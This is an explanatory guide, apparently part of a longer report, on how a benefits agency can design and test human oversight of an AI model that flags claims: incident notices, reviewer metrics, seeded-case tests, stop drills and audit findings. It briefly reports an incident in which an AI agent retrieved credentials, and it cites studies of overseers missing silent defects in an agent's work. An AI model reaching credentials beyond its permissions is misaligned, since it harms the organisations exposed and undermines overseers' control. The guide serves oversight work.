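Before its agents start work, the benefits agency could make the overseer responsible for notifying any outside organisation that an agent may have harmed, within 24 hours of anyone at the agency first suspecting the harm. If the deadline ran from the end of the investigation, a slow investigation could postpone the notice indefinitely. Her deputy would cover nights and weekends. Only the director could overrule her, and only in writing, as with her decisions to suspend the scores.

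The first notice can be short, but it should include what the agent appears to have done and when, what the agency doesn't yet know, whom to call and when the next update will come. The updates matter because early information can be wrong. In its email of 10 September, OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, but it said in a statement on 28 September that the model had retrieved some.

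Fast notices will sometimes be false alarms. If nine out of ten were false, and each took ten hours of the recipient's time at $60 an hour, recipients would waste $5,400 of work for every real incident. That is less than the harm the agency attributes to three wrongly stopped claims. The larger risk is that recipients stop reading the notices, so the agency should send one only when it can name a specific system or file that an agent may have affected.

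The overseer also needs to know whom to contact. Before an agent gains access to an outside service, the agency can record the name and telephone number of a security contact there. If an organisation has no recorded contact, she would call its switchboard and write to its public inbox, copying in the national cybersecurity authority.

Deadlines add up when several organisations are involved. If the software company has 24 hours to tell the agency and the agency has another 24 to tell the payroll service, the payroll service may wait two days even if both meet their deadlines. The contract could require the software company to directly warn any organisation it can identify, and to tell the agency at the same time.

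The agency will receive such notices too, and Services Australia's experience shows how they can be mishandled. The email went unread for almost 36 hours. Staff then rated the incident as low impact, and the prime minister's office learned of it nine days after the email arrived. Someone at the benefits agency should check the security inbox every day, including weekends, and telephone the overseer about any message that mentions an AI agent, however minor the damage looks.

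## Testing whether the roles work

A role map can name someone to check the security inbox every day, but the benefits agency may not learn that the person isn't checking it until a real warning goes unread. It could find out sooner by sending a test message on a Saturday. It should also test the other roles, both before the model goes live and while it is in use.

In the Playbook's notes on MAP 3.5, the subcategory on human oversight, NIST suggests evaluating oversight practices for "validity and reliability" and retesting them after extensive changes. NIST considers it vital to evaluate their effectiveness before deploying a system in a high-stakes setting. It doesn't define validity or reliability for oversight, or set a pass mark.

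A valid check measures what the organisation wants to know, and a reliable one gives similar results when someone repeats it. Suppose the overseer judges review quality by counting the files in which the reviewer has filled in the reason box. Anyone who repeated the count would get the same number, so the check is reliable. But it isn't valid, because a reviewer can fill in the box without opening the payslips.

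NIST also leaves open what counts as an extensive change. The agency could retest whenever the software company updates the model, the reviewers' screen is changed, the time per claim falls or a new type of claim enters the queue. Even a change meant to help needs a retest. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues followed a real oversight task for three months, and their changes to its interface had mixed success (*What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, 2026).

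### What to measure

At the agency, an override means releasing a flagged claim. The figures below assume careful review of 800 flags, half on sound claims and half on improper ones.

| Measure | Definition | Under careful review | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Override rate | Flags released ÷ flags reviewed | 320 of 800 (40%) | It counts good and bad overrides alike |
| Correct overrides | Sound claims released ÷ sound claims flagged | 280 of 400 (70%) | Someone has to know the right answers |
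| Incorrect overrides | Improper claims released ÷ improper claims flagged | 40 of 400 (10%) | Someone has to know the right answers |
| Time per case | Working time on each claim, by type of claim | 30 minutes on average | An open file may be an unread one |
| Differences between reviewers | Spread of these rates among people with similar claims | Override rates of about 33–47% | Reviewers may all make the same mistake |
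| Escalation time | Time from noticing a problem to a decision by someone who can act on it | Depends on the deadlines in the role map | It leaves out problems that nobody reports |
| Appeals upheld | Stopped claims that appeals officers reverse | 30 a month, if a quarter of wrongly stopped claimants appeal | It falls when appealing gets harder |

Some variation between reviewers is chance. If four reviewers each decide 200 randomly assigned claims and all have a true override rate of 40%, the standard deviation of one person's rate is √(0.4 × 0.6 ÷ 200), about 3.5 percentage points. Most of their rates would fall between 33% and 47%. A reviewer at 25% is probably working differently from the others, but you can't tell from the rates who is right.

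The agency should record the longest escalation delay as well as the median. If nine reports get a decision within an hour and one takes nine days, the median is still under an hour.

Appeals are the hardest measure to interpret, because the number of reversed decisions depends on how many claimants appeal. Weak reviewers wrongly stop 320 claims a month, so if a quarter of those claimants appeal, the appeals officers should reverse 80 decisions. If a confusing new form cuts the share who appeal to one in twenty, the officers will reverse only 16. Careful reviewers would have 30 decisions reversed under the old form, so a director who saw only the drop to 16 would think the reviewers had improved.

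### Why the override rate misleads

In Appendix C, NIST suggests collecting data on how often people overrule a system and why. The agency needs both because reviewers can reach a respectable override rate without reading anything.

If reviewers released 40% of flagged claims at random, they would release 160 of the 400 sound claims and 160 of the 400 improper ones. The total, 320, is the same number that careful reviewers release. But wrongly stopping the other 240 sound claims would cost $480,000, and releasing the 160 improper ones would cost $160,000. Adding $100,000 for the claims the model missed and $24,000 for the reviewers' time brings the monthly total to $764,000, compared with $404,000 for careful review.

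The override rate can also change while the quality of review stays the same. If a better model flagged 800 claims, of which 200 were sound, equally careful reviewers would release 140 sound claims and 60 improper ones. Their rate would fall from 40% to 25%, and a manager might wrongly conclude that they had become complacent.

An override rate near zero is more informative. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) argues that an operator who never overrides a machine with a known error rate isn't reviewing, even if the process document says otherwise. *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* (2026), a study of six state and county systems, judges whether oversight is nominal by how often reviewers reject recommendations. This measure can identify reviewers who approve everything, but the agency's reviewers who made releases at random would score well on it.

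Checking only the overrides isn't enough either. Careful reviewers are right in 280 of their 320 overrides (87.5%). Weak reviewers are right in 80 of their 100 (80%), which looks almost as good. But their main failure is not releasing 320 sound claims, and a sample of overrides would include none of those.

### Rechecking real decisions

The overseer can estimate the rate of correct overrides by having people recheck a random sample of stopped and released claims. Suppose they recheck 80 of each and find that 20 of the stopped claims were sound and 10 of the released ones were improper. If those proportions hold for all 480 claims stopped and 320 released that month, the reviewers stopped about 120 sound claims and released about 280, so they released about 70% of the sound claims they saw.

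A checker who knows what the reviewer decided may simply agree. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026), a paper on AI systems that make clinical decisions, describes a stricter method. Annotators don't see which system made a decision or how an automated judge labelled it, and they can write their own correction before seeing one drafted by a model. In a pilot, all ten annotators rated the same 50 errors to measure how far they agreed.

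The agency could do the same on a small scale. Suppose two checkers independently judge 100 stopped claims, each calls 75 of them improper, and they agree on 86. If each had picked 75 claims at random, they would still have agreed on 0.75² + 0.25² = 62.5% of them on average. Cohen's kappa, a common measure, divides the agreement beyond chance by the most there could be, which here gives (0.86 − 0.625) ÷ (1 − 0.625), or about 0.63. The checkers should discuss the 14 disputed claims before anyone uses their answers to judge a reviewer.

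### The seeded-case test

Rechecks are slow, and some claims never get a certain answer. The agency can avoid both problems by placing claims with known answers among the reviewers' ordinary work:

1. The overseer picks old claims with settled answers and changes the names and other identifying details. The mix should resemble the real queue, including some two-payroll cases and some self-employed claimants.
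2. The claims appear with a flag, like any others. The software blocks any payment or letter, so that no money goes to a person who doesn't exist.
3. If a reviewer asks for payslips, the overseer supplies prepared ones. Without them, the test would measure only whether reviewers can guess from the wage record.
4. The overseer counts how many sound and improper claims the reviewers release.

The agency should set the sample size and the pass mark before it starts testing. *Human review*, guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, recommends a test plan that states the sampling method, sample size, target accuracy and acceptable tolerance.

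The obvious pass mark is the break-even point from the cost comparison, where reviewers release 58% of sound claims. Suppose they release 70 of 100 seeded sound claims. An approximate 95% confidence interval for their true rate is p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n), where p is the rate in the test and n is the number of claims. This gives about 61–79%, which is entirely above 58%. If they release 35 of 50, also 70%, the interval is about 57–83%, which includes rates below 58%, so the agency can't rule out that the reviewers do more harm than good.

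The formula uses a normal approximation, which works poorly for very small samples or rates close to 0% or 100%. It also assumes the results are independent. If four reviewers each decide the same 25 claims, the agency has 100 decisions but less information than 100 independent decisions would provide, because all four may get the same difficult claim wrong.

Good reviewers can fail the test by chance. With 100 seeded claims, the team has to release at least 68 for the interval to lie above 58%, and reviewers whose true rate is 70% would fall short nearly 30% of the time. With 200 claims, the team has to release at least 130, and the same reviewers would fall short only about 5% of the time. A team that narrowly fails should therefore take a longer test before the agency retrains or replaces anyone.

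Reviewers could pass by releasing everything, so the test also needs improper claims. If they release 10 of 100 improper claims, the interval is about 4–16%. At 16%, they would release 64 of the month's 400 improper claims, and the break-even rate for sound claims would rise from 58% to 61%. The interval for the 70-out-of-100 result also starts at 61%, so these reviewers would only just pass.

Before launch, the agency can run the whole test at once. With 200 seeded claims of each kind, the test would take 200 hours and cost $12,000. Once the model is in use, the agency can spread the claims over six months, which adds about 67 a month to the 800 real ones.

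The logs may already contain a natural version of this test. A software glitch had shown wrong risk scores to staff screening calls to a child maltreatment hotline, and Chouldechova (2022) used it to study whether staff were more likely to override a recommendation when the score was wrong. The agency could similarly compare its reviewers' decisions on two-payroll claims with their decisions on other flags from the same weeks.

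Asking reviewers how well they did is a poor substitute for testing whether they find defects. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) distinguishes how carefully people think they checked an AI agent's work, whether they looked for further evidence, and whether they found and dealt with the defect. Participants completed six programming tasks in which the agent's work had no defect, a blatant one or a silent one. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a study, possibly the same experiment, of 36 people overseeing a coding agent. They missed silent defects but remained confident, because they had run generic checks instead of looking for evidence that would reveal the fault. Similarly, a reviewer who only confirms that the wage on the screen matches the employer's record would miss that there were two payrolls, because only the paydays would show it.

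The method also works for other roles. The overseer could receive a practice month of figures with 60 extra mistaken flags, to see whether she investigates. Two appeals officers could decide the same old appeal without knowing about each other.

### Testing staff fairly

Seeded cases involve some deception, because a reviewer spends half an hour on a claimant who doesn't exist. The ICO lists "mystery shopping" with deliberately misleading information as one way to check that human review is meaningful, but its short description doesn't cover how to treat the staff being tested.

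The agency should tell reviewers that some claims are tests, roughly how many there are and what will happen to the results, without saying which claims they are. It should consult staff representatives first. The agency depends on reviewers to report suspected faults, and they are less likely to do so if they feel tricked by secret tests, even though such tests might surprise them more. The agency also has to add staff time for the test claims so that they don't take time away from real claimants.

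If four reviewers share 100 seeded sound claims, each sees 25. The 95% interval around one reviewer's rate of 70% is then plus or minus 18 points, which is far too wide for ranking people or deciding their pay. The agency can use each mistake for training and judge the team on the pooled result. Reviewers should also be able to challenge the official answer, since they may have noticed something the checkers missed.

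Checking people can change which mistakes they make. In *Human Responses to AI Oversight*, Almog, Gauriot and colleagues (2024) studied umpires at top tennis tournaments after Hawk-Eye, an electronic review system, began to check their calls. The umpires made fewer mistakes overall but called balls in more often, which shifted the balance of their errors. The agency's reviewers might start paying doubtful claims if they believed the test was mainly about wrongful stops. This would show up in the seeded improper claims, so the agency should report both rates together.

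### Stop drills

The overseer's power to suspend the scores also needs a test. The Manage part of NIST's Playbook covers how to bypass or deactivate a system that isn't performing as intended. It suggests setting thresholds for doing so, regularly reviewing plans for backup systems, and deciding in advance what an updated system must achieve before it goes back into use.

The agency could start by testing a copy of the system. On an unannounced day, the independent tester changes the model so that it gives different scores to the 200 old claims it scores every morning. The tester then records when the overseer notices, when she decides to suspend the scores, when the scores stop, and when staff have switched to the backup procedure.

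Suppose a fault appears at 9:00. The overseer notices it at 11:00 and decides at 11:20 to stop the scores, but they continue until 14:50 because only a contractor has the password. Most of the delay comes after her decision. The role map is correct about her authority but can't show that she lacks the means to use it.

A copy may behave differently from the real system, so the agency should also hold a short live drill, perhaps once a year. Careful review saves $96,000 a month compared with paying every claim, or $600 an hour over 20 eight-hour days, so an hour without scores is a cheap test. If the agency uses AI agents, staff should check for work left half finished when the system stopped, such as a claim closed before its replacement was opened.

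One drill should take place while the overseer is on holiday, so that her deputy has to act. In another, the director could refuse the suspension. This would test whether he does so in writing and whether the overseer knows she can go to the chief executive. The ICO also suggests agreeing how long a backup procedure may run while developers fix the system. Without a limit, a backup that pays every claim unchecked could run for months.

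Before the scores return, someone should confirm that the logs from the stoppage still exist, because an engineer in a hurry to restart a system can easily overwrite them. NIST suggests preserving material for forensic, regulatory and legal review, and looking for the root cause.

### What audits of real systems have found

Many AI systems depend on human checking, but few studies have measured it in real workplaces. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a study of 86 deployed AI agent systems in which 74% relied mainly on human evaluation. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) finds that most work on oversight is either conceptual or based on controlled studies of artificial tasks. Randomised field trials are especially rare. *Better Together* (2025) presents one of the first in social services or criminal justice, a trial of child protection workers who use an algorithm.

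The US Veterans Benefits Administration (VBA) handles disability claims with software that calculates ratings and warns staff about possible mistakes. The software follows fixed rules and doesn't use machine learning, but staff can override it much as the agency's reviewers can release a flag. Staff made about 50,800 overrides between April and September 2024, according to the Department of Veterans Affairs Office of Inspector General's *Review of VBA's Process for System Overrides* (2026). The office checked a sample of 244 overrides.

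About 26,600 of these overrides concerned unnecessary re-examinations or counting the same symptoms twice. Of these, about 9,900, or 37% (90% confidence interval 27% to 47%), were unwarranted or lacked a valid justification. Staff were wrong to override in about 5,200 of those cases, and in the other 4,700 they were right to override but didn't give a proper reason.

VA OIG checked 46 of the roughly 24,100 overrides of three other types and found no mistakes. This is limited evidence that mistakes were rare. For one type, the auditors checked 10 of about 11,400 overrides. If a fifth of those 11,400 had been wrong, a sample of 10 would still have contained no mistakes about 11% of the time.

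VBA's own staff had reviewed another of the three types and found about 64% of the overrides accurate, while VA OIG judged all 24 in its sample warranted. Chance is unlikely to explain such a large gap, so the two teams probably applied different standards or looked at different kinds of cases. VBA had no published guidance on what a valid justification should contain, and all 31 staff members who discussed it with the auditors thought such guidance would help.

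VBA gave its quality teams the job of routinely checking overrides in January 2018, but dropped the procedure in February 2019 after finding that it was inefficient and that most overrides were correct. Some staff then took the lack of criticism as a sign that their overrides were correct. VBA has accepted all five of the auditors' recommendations, with target dates as late as March 2027. Because the audit sampled only overrides, it can't show how often staff followed a wrong warning or calculation.

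A regular quality check can also miss the main problem. VBA's software grants some death benefits to survivors without human involvement. VA OIG's *Review of Automated Decisions for Veterans' Service-Connected Death Claims* (2026) estimates that at least 8,000 of about 8,100 such decisions, or the letters about them, had a legal or procedural deficiency. Many left out evidence or findings that the law requires. Evidence supported most of the grants, but mistakes in at least 2% of the decisions led to at least $2.7 million in improper payments in a year.

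VBA reviewed these decisions with a checklist that focused on whether the software had extracted the data correctly and followed its own rules. A quality reviewer could complete the checklist correctly and still miss that a letter broke the law, so the check wasn't valid in the terms of MAP 3.5, though it may have been reliable.

The UK's ICO examined how more than 30 employers use automated recruitment tools and reported in March 2026, according to A&O Shearman's *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations*. Most employers believed that their managers made the decisions. But the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* describes frequent evidence that managers were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of low-scoring candidates. Managers gave high scorers a real review but merely clicked through the rejections of some other candidates.

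The ICO's finding is qualitative, and an employer could easily miss the same pattern in its statistics. If a manager spends ten minutes on each of 20 high scorers and 15 seconds on each of 80 low scorers, the average review time is more than two minutes per candidate. The employer would see the problem only if it reported review times separately for each range of scores.

### Records for an auditor

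An auditor should be able to pick any stopped claim and work out who made the decision, what they saw and what they had the power to do. For this, the agency needs to keep:

- the score, model version and screen text that the reviewer saw, with the documents they opened and any they requested;
- any provisional decision, the final decision, the reason, the times and the result of any appeal;
- the role map in force that day, including who was standing in for whom, and each reviewer's certificates and workload;
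- the test plans, seeded claims with their answers, recheck results and drill timings, including failures;
- each reported concern, suspension and written refusal, with the person who decided and when;
- changes to the model, the screen, the procedures or the contract.

The reason has to be specific enough to inform another person. "Reviewed and approved" would fit any claim, while "March payslips show two payrolls, on 1 and 29 March" gives a fact and the document that supports it. The agency should give reviewers examples of both before it marks them down for a poor reason.

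VBA's experience shows that an agency can keep records it can't use. Its system had logged 56,120 overrides in the six months, but the auditors estimated that almost 10% fell outside the review because the overrides couldn't be confirmed in the final decision. The dashboard included overrides that staff had reversed before finishing a case, covered only 90 days at a time and didn't show whether anyone had reviewed them. One office reported more than 15,000 overrides waiting for review. The agency should log final decisions separately from clicks and record whether someone has checked each sampled case.

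An organization can test its records by giving an internal auditor one day to reconstruct 20 randomly chosen decisions from them. If the auditor has to ask the reviewer what happened, the records are incomplete.

### Warning signs

Most of these signs have an innocent explanation as well as a worrying one, so the agency should investigate before it blames anyone.

| Warning sign | Likely causes | Remedy |
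|---|---|---|
| Reviewers almost never override a model that makes known mistakes | Automation bias, too little time or pressure from managers | Run a seeded test; check the hours per claim; remove any limit on overrides |
| The override rate is steady but seeded results get worse | Reviewers release claims by habit or to meet a quota | Read the reasons; drop the quota; retrain on recent failures |
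| The override rate drops suddenly | A better model, a new screen or a heavier workload | Recheck stopped claims; retest if the screen or workload changed |
| One reviewer's rate is far from the others' | Different claims, a gap in skill or better judgement than colleagues | Give everyone the same practice claims and discuss the answers |
| Some score ranges get only seconds of attention | Reviewers treat the score as the decision | Report time by score range; hide the score until they record a first view |
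| Reasons are blank or identical | No standard for a valid reason, or a default text | Require a fact and a document; remove the default |
| Reviewers are confident but miss seeded mistakes | Generic checks and no feedback | Teach the check that would expose each fault; share results |
| Appeals fall while rechecks find more wrongful stops | A confusing letter or a harder form | Test the letter on claimants; reopen the affected claims |
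| Nobody reports a concern for months | Fear of blame, an unclear route or faults that nobody notices | Plant a fault; protect people who report; follow up every report |
| Overrides wait months for a quality check | Too few checkers, or a tool that can't filter cases | Check a random sample; assign hours to it; fix the tool |
| A drill misses its time limit | Missing access, an absent deputy or doubt about who decides | Give access to the overseer and deputy; correct the role map; repeat the drill |
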